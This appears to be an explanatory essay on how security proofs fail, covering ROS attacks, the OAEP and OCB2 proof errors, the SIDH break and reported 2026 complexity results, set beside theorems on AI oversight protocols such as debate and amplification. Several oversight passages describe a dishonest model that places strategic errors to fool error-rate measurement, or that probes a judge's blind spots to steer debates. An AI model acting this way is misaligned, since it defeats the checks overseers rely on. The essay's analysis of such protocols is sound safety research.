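In 2019 Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues calculated in *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* that such a forgery takes 2^62 steps with 15 open sessions and fewer than 2^45 with 127. In 2021 Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues eliminated most of the searching in *On the (in)security of ROS*. Their attacker prepares two possible values of c for each of 256 sessions and labels them 0 and 1. He gives the sessions weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that a choice of labels can represent any 256-bit number in binary. Then he computes the hash for his forged message and, in each session, uses the value whose label matches the corresponding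 bit of the hash. The attack takes a few seconds against blind signatures, a related type in which the signer doesn't see the message. It also works against CoSi and the two-round version of MuSig, two of the multi-signature schemes that Drijvers and colleagues had attacked.

The attacks showed that the security proofs for MuSig and two other schemes were wrong, because those proofs claimed to cover concurrent sessions. Some of the other schemes that Benhamouda and colleagues attacked have proofs that cover only sequential sessions or a limited number of concurrent ones. Those proofs are still correct, but they give little assurance about a server that has to sign for hundreds of customers at once.

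CoSi had no security proof until Drijvers and colleagues gave one, which holds if signers run one session at a time and everyone in the group knows the secret key for the public key they registered. They also proposed mBCJ, which allows concurrent sessions. With it, 16,384 signers signed a message together in about two seconds. Its signatures are more than twice as large as ordinary ones, and Nick, Ruffing and Seurin set out to avoid this drawback in *MuSig2*.

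### A guarantee that survives combination

*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) offers a way to prove a protocol secure once and then use it anywhere. The designer first describes an ideal version of the task, carried out by a trusted party. If the protocol is meant to work like a sealed envelope, for example, the trusted party stores a bit and reveals it when its owner says so. The protocol is universally composable if every attack on it can be matched by an attack on the ideal version, such that an observer cannot tell which version is running, even while running other protocols with the same people at the same time.

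A designer can then plan a larger system around the trusted party and replace that party with the protocol. The system stays secure no matter how many copies of the protocol run. In the envelope game, the prover would be unable to swap envelopes, because the trusted party never gives him anything to copy.

Universal composability is harder to prove. To show that a protocol run on its own leaks nothing, cryptographers often imagine rewinding the verifier, but they can't rewind an observer who is in the middle of other conversations. For some tasks, including digital sealed envelopes, two parties can't achieve universal composability without outside help, such as a random string that both trust. Any definition that guarantees security alongside arbitrary other protocols has the same limit, because cryptographers have proved that this guarantee is equivalent to a variant of universal composability.

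The ideal version of debate might be an adviser who gives only the right answer. A real debate also shows a judge pages of persuasive text, which the judge may act on elsewhere. A designer replacing the adviser with a debate would need to account for that text, perhaps by letting only the verdict leave the debate.

### Errors in a tree of copies

An amplification tree with ten levels, in which every question is split in two, contains 1,023 calls. If each call independently goes wrong 0.1% of the time, the probability of at least one error is

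1 − 0.999^1023 ≈ 64%.

Errors matter more in some tasks than in others. If the tree reports whether a total is even or odd, a second error cancels the first, and the answer is wrong about 44% of the time. If all 1,023 copies vote on the same question, a few errors make no difference. But if the tree checks that no passage in a contract is unfair, a single false alarm normally changes the verdict on a fair contract.

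These figures apply to accidental errors. A dishonest model could deliberately make one error per tree, in the top call. Its error rate would be 1 in 1,023, just under 0.1%, but every final answer would be wrong. Measuring the average error rate can't distinguish this model from an honest one with the same rate.

How likely a main AI system is to exploit the helper systems that train or check it depends on how it is trained. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates training methods on opportunity, meaning how easily the main system could exploit its helpers, and incentive, meaning how much it would gain. Amplification by imitation scores high on opportunity but low on incentive, while debate scores medium on opportunity and high on incentive. The paper states that these ratings are subjective.

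### Christiano's proposals

In 2016, Christiano proposed reliability amplification as a remedy for accumulating errors. Three copies of a model discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for the proposals it approves of, and one of those with the most votes wins. If each copy independently has a small probability ε of being bad, two or more are bad with probability about 3ε². The vote then fails at about the same rate, provided that two good copies can always recognise each other's proposals.

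Suppose each cycle combines ten calls to make the model more capable, then uses a vote of three to make it more reliable. In this best case, the failure rate changes as follows:

| Failure rate at the start | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 13% |

The scheme works only if the model's error rate before voting is below roughly 0.3%, because voting then removes errors faster than the extra calls add them.

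Christiano listed further conditions for voting to help. Voting can't reduce a 1% failure rate if there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good copies can't agree on which good answer to choose. The copies also need roughly equal abilities, since a bad copy much cleverer than the others could persuade them to choose its answer. As with human judges, voting increases the error rate on any question that the model usually gets wrong.

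*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk about combining different models, describes a system that can decline to answer when the models disagree. It assumes any adversary controls fewer than half of them. The guarantees depend on how much the good models' answers overlap, so models that are all safe but rarely give the same answer may produce little output. The speaker acknowledges that finding good models needs other research.

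Christiano's second proposal, security amplification, deals with rare inputs that make a model behave badly. An attacker will look for such inputs, so a low average failure rate offers little protection. Each round of amplification is meant to multiply the difficulty of finding one, so that after enough rounds nobody could find one in practice.

Christiano's candidate method, meta-execution, splits a task so finely that each copy handles a piece of the input that may be too small to contain an attack. A commenter objected that the copies together can still carry out any computation. A malicious input could therefore contain a program that they run one step at a time, without any single copy seeing anything suspicious. Christiano later added that meta-execution can't work on its own.

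MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* objects to the whole approach on the grounds that Christiano could answer individual difficulties, but each answer seemed to make another one worse. The voting scheme has a similar tension, because copies that spend time arguing have less time to think about the task.

### Debates as parts of larger systems

An organisation that relied on debate would run thousands of debates, often with the same judges, and would choose new questions based on earlier verdicts. The guarantee for doubly-efficient debate holds for each question separately, so how the questions were chosen doesn't matter as long as each debate meets the theorem's conditions. The basic protocol for random human answers gives the wrong verdict up to 40% of the time. By a standard bound, repeating each debate 576 times and taking the majority verdict is enough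 to keep the chance of any error in 1,000 debates below 1%.

Sharing a judge makes those conditions harder to meet. A judge who remembers last week's debates, or has come to distrust one of the debaters, doesn't give the independent answers that Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume. AISI warns that human biases are correlated over time as well as between judges. Suppose there are some questions a judge always gets wrong, and they make up one in a thousand. A dishonest debater who can later check the judge's answers to 1,000 random questions has a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and can then try to steer future debates towards it.

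The choice of questions matters more in prover-estimator debate, where the guarantee is an average over a set of questions. If the prover is right on 99% of that set, a system that picks follow-up questions could still ask mostly about the remaining 1%. The worst-case guarantees in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* don't have this weakness. AISI also points out that current theorems guarantee nothing about a question with no perfect answer, and a larger system may well ask such questions. It suggests trying to prove the weaker property that debate returns the model's honest best guess.

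Some systems will use one debate's verdict as a fact in a later argument. The K-Lipschitz condition from doubly-efficient debate covers part of this case. If a larger computation relies on human answers, and the human is replaced with a debate whose probability of returning yes is always within δ of the human's, the probability that the whole computation returns yes changes by less than K × δ. With K = 5 and δ = 0.1%, that is less than 0.5%. If K is as large as the number of steps, the bound can become useless. The condition also assumes independent answers, so it doesn't cover a model that coordinates its errors across debates.

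Threshold theorems in other fields show how to make a long computation reliable when its parts sometimes fail. AISI lists a version for natural-language arguments as an open problem. Such a theorem would have to specify which errors it covers, because a model's errors can do far more damage if they are strategic than if they are random.

A debate-trained model can also be used in a system with no judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that after training, Alice and Bob run the protocol without a human, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. The theorem assumes a judge who resolves their disputes, so users now depend on Bob to object when Alice's answer is flawed and only then. A company that deploys Alice alone, for example as a coding assistant, loses Bob's check too, and relies on what Alice learned in debates carrying over to the new task.

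## Mistakes in definitions and proofs

In most of the failures so far, the theorem was true but its assumptions didn't hold where people used the protocol. A mistake in the proof may let an attacker break the protocol even when every assumption holds. If the definition is wrong, the theorem is true but is about the wrong property. For example, someone might prove that an encryption method resists eavesdroppers, although its users face attackers who can also send messages. Two encryption standards had these problems. The proof behind OAEP established a weaker property than people believed, and the theorem about OCB2 was false.

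### The missing step in OAEP

RSA is a trapdoor permutation, a function f that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly reverse. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway proposed OAEP, which mixes a message with random bits before applying such a function. The sender picks a random string r and uses two hash functions, G and H, to compute

s = (message, then a run of zeros) ⊕ G(r)
t = r ⊕ H(s)
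ciphertext = f(s, t).

The receiver reverses f, recovers r from t and H(s), and removes G(r) from s. If the zeros don't reappear, the receiver rejects the ciphertext.

OAEP became the industry standard for RSA encryption, perhaps partly because people believed that someone had proved it secure against adaptive attackers. Such an attacker holds a target ciphertext and can get any other ciphertext decrypted. Users needed protection against these attackers, but Shoup showed in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) that nobody had proved that OAEP provides it.

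The belief depended on two valid theorems that used different definitions of "plaintext aware". The 1994 paper proved that OAEP is plaintext aware in the original sense, which roughly means that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without knowing the message inside. A 1998 paper redefined the term and proved that any scheme meeting the new definition resists adaptive attackers, but nobody had shown that OAEP met it. The 1994 proof covers only a "lunchtime" attacker, who loses access to decryption before receiving the target ciphertext.

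Proofs of this kind have to answer the attacker's decryption requests without using the secret key. The 1994 proof does so by looking through the attacker's own queries to G and H, which it treats as random oracles. An attacker who has never asked for G(r) has almost no chance of making the zeros come out right, so the proof can safely reject his ciphertext. But once the target exists, the sender has already used G(r), and the attacker may be able to reuse it without asking. Suppose he knows the target's s and t. He picks any change Δ to the message and computes

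s′ = s ⊕ (Δ, then zeros)
t′ = t ⊕ H(s) ⊕ H(s′).

The receiver computes t′ ⊕ H(s′), which equals t ⊕ H(s), so r and G(r) are unchanged. The zeros therefore reappear, and the message comes out altered by Δ. The attacker asks for this decryption and undoes the change to get the original message. The proof's method would have wrongly rejected this request, because the attacker never asked for G(r).

This trick gives an attacker who cannot reverse f a real attack if f leaves s readable and lets him turn an encryption of t into one of t′. Shoup didn't know whether any such trapdoor permutation exists, but proved that one exists relative to a certain oracle. Standard reductions also hold relative to any oracle, so none of them can prove OAEP secure for every trapdoor permutation. RSA allows a similar change by multiplication, and Shoup pointed out that this could make a version of OAEP insecure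 if it combined the components of t by multiplication instead of exclusive-or.

RSA-OAEP, the version people used, turned out to be secure in the random oracle model, though Shoup says this happened "essentially by accident, rather than by design". He sketched a proof for RSA with exponent 3. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues then proved in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* that the scheme is secure for every exponent. Their proof requires that s alone, not just the whole pair (s, t), be hard to recover from the output of f. RSA meets this requirement if it is hard to invert, because someone who could recover s from two related ciphertexts could find the rest by solving a linear equation.

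The repaired proof gives a weaker guarantee because its reduction has to run the attacker twice. An attacker with advantage ε therefore yields a method of breaking RSA that succeeds with probability of only about ε²/4, or one in four trillion if ε is one in a million. Boldyreva notes in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* that the analysis also considers only an attacker with a single target ciphertext. Shoup's alternative, OAEP+, replaces the zeros with a hash of r and the message. An attacker who changes the message then needs a new hash, which he can't compute without knowing r.

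The mistaken belief about OAEP lasted about six years, and its discovery produced no attack on RSA-OAEP.

### A false theorem about OCB2

OCB2 encrypts a message and adds a tag meant to reveal tampering. Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and it became an ISO standard in 2009. The theorem was false, but the first attack did not appear until late 2018, about 14 years after publication. Inoue, Iwata, Minematsu and Poettering published a full set of attacks in 2019.

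OCB2 computes L by encrypting a nonce with a block cipher E under a secret key. It then hides the cipher's inputs with masks such as 2L and 4L. Multiplication here is a special operation on 128-bit strings, under which 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. In the table, "len" is a fixed block that records the length of the last message block, which is full in both cases.

| | One-block message M₁ | Two-block message M₁, M₂ |
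|---|---|---|
| First ciphertext block, C₁ | M₁ ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len) | 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M₁) |
| Second ciphertext block, C₂ | None | M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ len) |
| Tag | E(6L ⊕ M₁) | E(12L ⊕ M₁ ⊕ M₂) |

The simplest attack needs one encrypted message:

1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt two blocks, the first of which is len. He receives C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len). Since he knows M₂, he can also compute M₂ ⊕ C₂ = E(4L ⊕ len).
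2. Using the same nonce, he sends the receiver a single block, C₁ ⊕ len, with M₂ ⊕ C₂ as its tag.
3. The receiver decrypts the block by combining it with E(2L ⊕ len) and gets 2L ⊕ len.
4. The receiver computes the tag for that message, E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ len). Since 6L ⊕ 2L = 4L, this is E(4L ⊕ len), which matches the attacker's tag.

The forgery succeeds every time, even if the block cipher is perfect. It also meets the theorem's conditions, under which the sender never repeats a nonce but an attacker can submit any ciphertext. Inoue and co-authors then showed how an attacker could forge messages of their choice and decrypt other people's messages.

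The error in the proof was using an earlier theorem without checking its condition. OCB2 applies a mask both before and after the cipher for ordinary blocks, but only before it for the last block and the tag. The theorem guarantees that both uses are secure as long as nobody uses the same mask in both ways. A sender who encrypts one message per nonce never does. But an attacker can have the sender encrypt a two-block message, in which the first block is ordinary, and then give the receiver a one-block message, in which the first block is also the last. The sender and receiver then use the same mask, 2L, in different ways, so the theorem no longer applies.

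The security proofs for OAEP and OCB2 both had gaps where one result was supposed to support another. OAEP could still be proved secure when used with RSA, but OCB2 was insecure and had to be changed.

### The error in prover-estimator debate

A theorem about AI oversight has also needed correction. In June 2025 a preprint introduced prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits a claim into parts and an estimator assigns them probabilities. The July 2026 version reports an error in the main theorem and repairs it. The repair changes the definition of stability.

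The two definitions measure Bob's errors differently. A marginal probability is his estimate that one part is true, whatever the answers to the others. A conditional probability is his estimate once he knows the answers to the earlier parts. In the June 2025 version, an argument was stable if changing each conditional probability by less than ε, whatever the earlier answers, changed the probability of the conclusion by less than

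ρ × ε, with ρ less than 1.

The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities. An argument is now ρ-stable if

(Bob's error about the conclusion) ≤ ρ × (his largest marginal error about any part),

however his errors about different parts are related.

The paper explains the error only briefly, so the two examples below are worked out from the definitions and rules. The first example has three parts, all true, and a conclusion that follows if at least two of them are true. Suppose Bob says that all three parts are false with probability ε, and that otherwise all three are true. His marginal error about each part is ε. But if the first part is false, he is certain that the second is false too, so his conditional error about the second part is 1.

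With ε = 10%, this argument met the old definition for ρ = ½. If no conditional error exceeds 10%, the probability of at least two errors is at most

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%,

which is below the permitted 5%. Bob's estimates make the conclusion false 10% of the time, but the old definition says nothing about them, because one of his conditional errors is far above 10%. An honest Alice who sees only the marginal probabilities would find three small errors and might expect an even smaller one in the conclusion.

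The same example shows why ρ can't be below 1 under the new definition, which means an argument can keep errors from growing quickly but can't guarantee that they shrink. If some set of wrong answers would change the conclusion, Bob can assign probability ε to that whole set. Then none of his marginal errors is larger than ε, but his error about the conclusion is exactly ε.

The second example shows why the protocol couldn't simply keep using conditional probabilities. Suppose again that Alice defends a false claim with ten parts, and Bob says that each is equally likely to be the one false part. Under the June 2025 rules, the probability that Alice could challenge for a part was Bob's estimate given the answers that the random draw had picked for earlier parts. She can always challenge the tenth:

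| Answers drawn for the first nine parts | Chance | Bob's probability that the tenth is true | Alice's challenge | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is false | 90% | 1 | Too high | 0.1 |
| All are true | 10% | 0 | Too low | 0.9 |

The draw is independent of the real answers, so the tenth part is true nine times in ten in both rows. If Bob's later estimates depend on the draw, Alice gains 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 on average, before the round's weighting, so she can gain from a false claim without knowing where the error is. With marginal probabilities, Bob's estimate for the tenth part is always 90%, and she gains nothing on average.

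### What the correction costs

The new definition changes what the theorem guarantees. In the table, n is the length of the question in bits, d the number of levels in the argument, q the number of parts in each split, and η the margin of error in the soundness guarantee.

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that stability covers | Small conditional errors | Marginal errors, however related |
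| Honest Alice's average reward | At least (1 − ε)/n | At least 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| Size of Bob's circuit, up to a constant factor | q × 2^(2q) × n × d²/η² | q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² |

The first version tied the honest reward to the length of the question instead of the length of the argument. For a question of 1,000 bits whose argument takes a million steps, it claimed to guarantee a reward of about one in a thousand if the argument was stable. The preprint presented this as an important advantage for training. If Bob chose parts at random, developers would expect to run about a million debates before he found a false step, but with the larger reward, about a thousand debates could give a useful signal.

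The corrected reward depends on the kind of argument. The simplest way to check a computation of T steps is to split it into halves repeatedly, so that each claim is true only if both halves are correct. Suppose both halves are correct, and Bob gives each a probability ε of being wrong. If he also says that they are never wrong together, he gives the whole claim a probability 2ε of being wrong. So ρ is 2. The number of levels is log₂ T, and the honest reward is guaranteed to be at least

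1/2^(log₂ T + 1) = 1/(2T).

For a million steps, that is one in two million, no better than letting Bob search at random. This matters because anyone can split a computation this way, whereas the more favourable arguments need a special structure.

The paper's example of a stable argument is a majority vote, for which ρ = 4. One way to get this figure is to assume that at least three quarters of the parts support the right conclusion. At least a quarter of the parts would then have to be wrong to reverse the majority. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the average share of wrong parts is at most ε, so the probability that a quarter or more are wrong is at most 4ε. This holds even if the errors are strongly correlated.

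Majority votes can do better than halves, even though 4 is larger than 2, because they can have more parts and so need fewer levels. With 16 parts per vote, five levels cover about a million items, and the honest reward is at least 1/4⁶, or one in 4,096. But the factor 2^(3q) in the bound on Bob's circuit rises from 2⁶ to 2⁴⁸. Many computations also aren't majority votes, since a single wrong step can change the result.

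Even if the original theorem had been right, it would have been no more practical. For an argument of n² steps and ε = 10%, its formula gives about 12,800 parts per split, before any constant factor. The factor 2^(2q) in the size of Bob's circuit would then be 2^25,600. So the correction removed a guarantee about how rewards grow with the length of a question, but not a protocol that developers could have run. The correction matters more for the claim that almost any checkable argument could be made stable, because the preprint's proof for its method, a majority vote over independent evidence, used the old definition.

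### A debate theorem checked by computer

A computer has checked every step of a proof of one other debate theorem. Irving announced in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023) that he had formalised the main theorem of doubly-efficient debate for random human answers. He used Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions and from results it has already accepted. Irving called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the main purpose was to learn Lean.

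The Lean version has three players, Alice, Bob and a verifier, Vera, who decides the debate if Bob rejects one of Alice's probabilities. Lean has checked that an honest Alice or Bob wins with the stated probability against every opposing strategy the definitions allow, provided the task isn't too sensitive to small changes in human answers. It has also checked how many questions each player asks the oracle.

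The Lean formalisation of the 2023 theorem rules out the kinds of mistakes found in OAEP and OCB2 for that theorem. In Lean, nobody could have applied the earlier result about masks without first proving that no mask was used in both ways. Lean would also have rejected a proof about one meaning of "plaintext aware" as a proof about the other. But the formalisation does not cover the later work on prover-estimator debate, so it offers no protection against errors there.

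The Lean version also differs from the theorem in the paper. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page in the Lean package index Reservoir, it counts only oracle queries as time and doesn't cover memory use. Its sensitivity condition is slightly less demanding, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. Where the constants differ, Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the ones in Lean.

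The most important difference is that the Lean version takes each random bit from an outside source, whereas the published protocol relies on numbers from isolated copies of the debaters. Applying the Lean proof to the published protocol would therefore require a further argument that these numbers are as good as outside randomness. They aren't if Alice's copy can see the other copy's number.

Even a complete formalisation could not show that the definitions describe real people. Suppose people approved almost any step that Alice described as standard practice. Lean would accept an oracle that behaved this way, and the theorem would still be true, because the oracle's answers are correct by definition.

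Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work if the oracle gives wrong answers to some limited set of questions. If someone proves that it can, Lean could check that this conclusion follows from the assumed limit on errors. Finding out whether human errors stay within that limit would take experiments with people.

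## Hardness assumptions that proved false

Even a proof that Lean accepts can depend on the assumption that some problem is hard, and that assumption can be false. If someone finds a fast algorithm for the problem, the reduction is still valid, but it no longer rules out an attack on the protocol.

How much protection remains depends on the reduction. Suppose the best algorithm for the problem improves from 2^128 steps to 2^90. A reduction that takes no longer than the attack still guarantees that an attacker needs 2^90 steps, but one that squares the attack's running time guarantees only 2^45.

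A fast algorithm for the problem doesn't necessarily break the protocol, because a reduction shows only that breaking the protocol would solve the problem. Someone who could tell AES from a random permutation might still be unable to forge a CBC-MAC tag. But in some protocols, solving the problem gives the attacker the key.

### SIDH and its extra points

Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH (Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman) in 2011 as a way for two people to agree on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It uses isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another, and a chain of small isogenies is like a walk from curve to curve. In the smallest version of SIKE, an encryption scheme built on SIDH, Alice takes a secret walk of 216 steps from a public starting curve, and Bob takes one of 137 steps. They send each other the curves they reached. Each then repeats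 their own walk from the other's endpoint, and both arrive at equivalent curves, from which they derive the key.

Bob's directions refer to points on the starting curve, so he can't follow them from Alice's endpoint without help. So that he can, Alice also publishes where her secret map sends two agreed points, and Bob publishes the same kind of information for her.

The security proof assumed that nobody could work out the shared key from the endpoints and these extra points. Mathematicians had already studied how hard it is to find a walk between two given curves, but the protocol introduced the version with extra points. In 2017 Petit showed that the extra points made some variants of SIDH insecure, though not the versions proposed for use.

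Castryck and Decru broke the key exchange SIDH, and with it the encryption scheme SIKE, in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, which they posted in the summer of 2022. A few weeks earlier, the American standards agency NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for quantum-resistant encryption. The attacker guesses the beginning of Bob's secret walk between elliptic curves, uses the extra points Bob publishes to join two curves into a two-dimensional surface, and applies a chain of maps to that surface. By a theorem that Kani published in 1997, the surface splits back into two curves if the guess is right, and it almost never does if the guess is wrong. Once the attacker finds the right guess, he moves on to the next step of the walk. Bob had about 2^217 possible walks, but a few hundred tests are enough to find the one he took.

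| Version of SIKE | Intended to be as hard to break as | Time to recover a key on one processor core |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | AES with a 128-bit key | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | AES with a 192-bit key | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | AES with a 256-bit key | 20 hours 37 minutes |

A later version of their program broke SIKEp434 in about ten minutes. The largest version of SIKE should have taken about 2^128 times as much work to break as the smallest, but it took only 20 times as much. Longer keys therefore wouldn't have helped, and Robert soon showed that a different starting curve wouldn't either. The attack doesn't apply to the older problem, in which nobody publishes extra points.

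This assumption is unrealistic by the earlier test. The attacker used only public information and the reduction was correct, but the problem assumed to be hard was easy.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a much more widely used assumption. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying every clause in a list. It holds that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest lists with n variables. The two companies released their papers within six hours of each other. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm takes about

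2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so no constant c works.

Both algorithms count the solutions of a formula instead of searching for one. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with three on/off switches and two rules: switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, one can't count the solutions to each separately and multiply. The algorithm replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend:

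(1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3.

At T = 0 this is the original puzzle. At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts, one with three solutions and the other with one, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. In general, the total is 5 − 2T. The line's height of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 are therefore enough to work back to 5 at T = 0 without counting the original puzzle's solutions directly. With many switches, the line becomes a complicated curve whose slopes take a lot of computation to find. OpenAI's proof shows how to keep the total computation below the hypothesis's limit when n is large enough.

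Formulas that are "large enough" here are too large for any real computation. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's sharpest proof. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables, the proven running time beats trying every setting only when the formula's size has more than a billion binary digits. Anthropic's algorithm gains an advantage at smaller sizes. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved it to beat the best older methods at about 2^420 clauses when there are as many clauses as variables, which is still far more clauses than there are atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can offer an advantage below about 2^6000 variables.

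A somewhat faster 3-SAT algorithm would not necessarily break a cipher either. Suppose a formula that describes a search for a 256-bit key has 100,000 variables. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/10) steps on a formula with n variables would need 2^10,000 steps, while trying every key takes only 2^256. Fortnow argues that the same is true of other problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the faster algorithm gives no improvement.

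P versus NP remains open. If P = NP, a computer could find a solution in polynomial time whenever it could check one in polynomial time, and neither collision-resistant hashing nor public-key encryption could be secure in the usual sense. The October algorithms are far from polynomial. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) notes that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 is still plausible, and proves it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε above 0. Many old reductions still work with this hypothesis, but they give weaker conclusions.

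### Elliptic curves

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the secret key is a number s, and the public key is the point you get by adding a fixed point to itself s times. Finding s from the public key is the discrete logarithm problem. For well-chosen curves, the standard attack, Pollard's rho, takes about 2^(b/2) steps for a b-bit key. cryptography.consulting's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* lists 2^80 operations for a 160-bit curve, 2^128 for the widely used curve P-256, and 2^192 for P-384.

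Within days of the October refutations, Akshima, Bacho and colleagues in Bochum used OpenAI's counting method to build a faster algorithm for this problem. According to kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a report on the Czech site Root.cz, its expected running time is

2^(O(b / (log b)^(1/4))).

This is subexponential, because the exponent grows more slowly than b. Whether it threatens real keys depends on the hidden constant. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the algorithm needs about 2^152 steps for P-256, compared with 2^128 for Pollard's rho. It becomes faster than Pollard's rho only when keys exceed 65,536 bits, or 2^256 bits if the constant is 2.

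A subexponential attack means that keys must grow more for each gain in security, but the system may still be usable. RSA has faced such attacks for decades. By NIST's estimates, a 3,072-bit RSA key gives about as much protection as P-256, and doubling the exponent in the attacker's work takes a 15,360-bit key, five times the length. Under the Bochum formula, which is much closer to exponential, moving from a 256-bit curve to a 512-bit one would still multiply the exponent by 1.94, compared with 2 for a fully exponential attack.

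A second preprint, from Zhejiang University, gave an algorithm that needs no randomness, and people on social media announced that elliptic-curve signatures had been broken. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, Kanno (2026) applied the preprint's procedure to P-256 and found that a single step would take far more work than Pollard's rho. Kanno saw no reason in the preprint to lower the 128-bit security estimate for P-256, but didn't rule out faster variants.

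Kanno wrote on 30 November. That week the US National Security Agency warned of "recent discoveries" affecting cryptography in current use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that AI models had found a major weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography.

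*Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) describes a consensus that P-256 offers significantly less than 128 bits of security, but notes that no public paper explains why. It is therefore unclear whether the weakness is related to the Bochum algorithm. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) quotes the NSA's advice to use quantum-resistant methods where possible and otherwise the strongest approved older methods. Those older methods include P-384, which suggests that longer keys still help, although they did not help with SIDH.

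### Which oversight protocols need a hard problem

These failures don't affect the theorems about debate. Those theorems either allow the dishonest debater unlimited computing power or compare debaters directly, so they don't need any problem to be hard. Several protocols with a single prover do depend on hardness assumptions.

| Protocol | Problem that must be hard | Other main condition |
|---|---|---|
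| Debate, including the doubly-efficient and prover-estimator versions | None | An honest opponent who can carry out the required strategy |
| Self-proving models, Amit and colleagues | None | A verification program that someone has proved sound |
| Statistically sound protocols, Chen and colleagues | None | A robust computation |
| Rewindable proofs, Guan and colleagues | None | A robust computation and a prover with no memory outside the verifier's control |
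| Hash-based protocol, Chen and colleagues | Finding two inputs with the same hash | A robust computation |
| Signed answers, Chiesa and colleagues | Finding two inputs with the same hash, and forging signatures | A trusted signer |

A protocol is "statistically sound" if even a prover with unlimited computing power can rarely get a false claim accepted. Chen and colleagues give both statistically sound and hash-based protocols for robust computations, and the hash function greatly reduces the verifier's work. Consider a computation that asks a million questions, tolerates 5% wrong answers and has a depth of 20 steps. Apart from reading the input, and ignoring smaller factors, the statistically sound verifier's time scales with 0.05 × 1,000,000 × 20 = 1,000,000, while the hash-based verifier's time scales with 1/0.05 = 20.

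Rewinding removes most of this extra work. After a reusable preparatory step, the verifier's time no longer depends on the size of the computation. Guan and colleagues found that the rewound prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than Flock, a fast proof system that uses hashing, on the same ordinary computation. One reason is that Flock is designed for 128 bits of security, because it has to withstand a cheat who retries in private. A rewound prover gets only one attempt per run, in view of the verifier, so Guan and colleagues considered 40 bits enough.

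If answers are signed, the choice of signature scheme affects which hardness assumptions are needed. Chiesa and colleagues need only collision-resistant hash functions, because one can build signatures from these. But a laboratory that signed its results with P-256 would also be relying on a hardness assumption about elliptic curves.

In debate, hard problems can help the dishonest side. The obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 works because Bob can't factor the number, so a fast factoring algorithm would let him find the false claim. P = NP would ruin the hash-based protocols, but it would also mean that numbers can be factored in polynomial time, which could help Bob. A factoring algorithm helps him only if he has it. If only Alice has it, she can write an argument with a flaw that she can find and he can't.

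### Whether oversight should rely on cryptography

Guan and colleagues argue that AI progress makes cryptographic assumptions a doubtful basis for oversight. Practical proof systems depend on unproven assumptions, from standard ones such as collision resistance to "more aggressive ones chosen for concrete efficiency". The paper cites the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Bochum algorithm as signs that AI is putting such assumptions under greater scrutiny.

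Those two results are weak evidence about real systems, since neither gives a faster attack at any key size in use. The weakness reported in December is better evidence. Cryptographers have studied elliptic curves since the 1980s, and P-256 was a standard choice, unlike SIDH, which was experimental.

The record of standard assumptions still offers some reassurance, because they have usually weakened slowly and in public. In 2005, researchers described a theoretical way to find collisions in the hash function SHA-1, but nobody produced one until 2017, which left twelve years to replace the function. RSA users lengthened their keys as factoring methods improved. SIDH was broken suddenly, but its assumption was only eleven years old and involved extra information that attackers could exploit. The December reports concern elliptic curves, and Wang also mentions a quantum attack on lattice-based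 encryption that is far from practical. Neither gives a way to find hash collisions.

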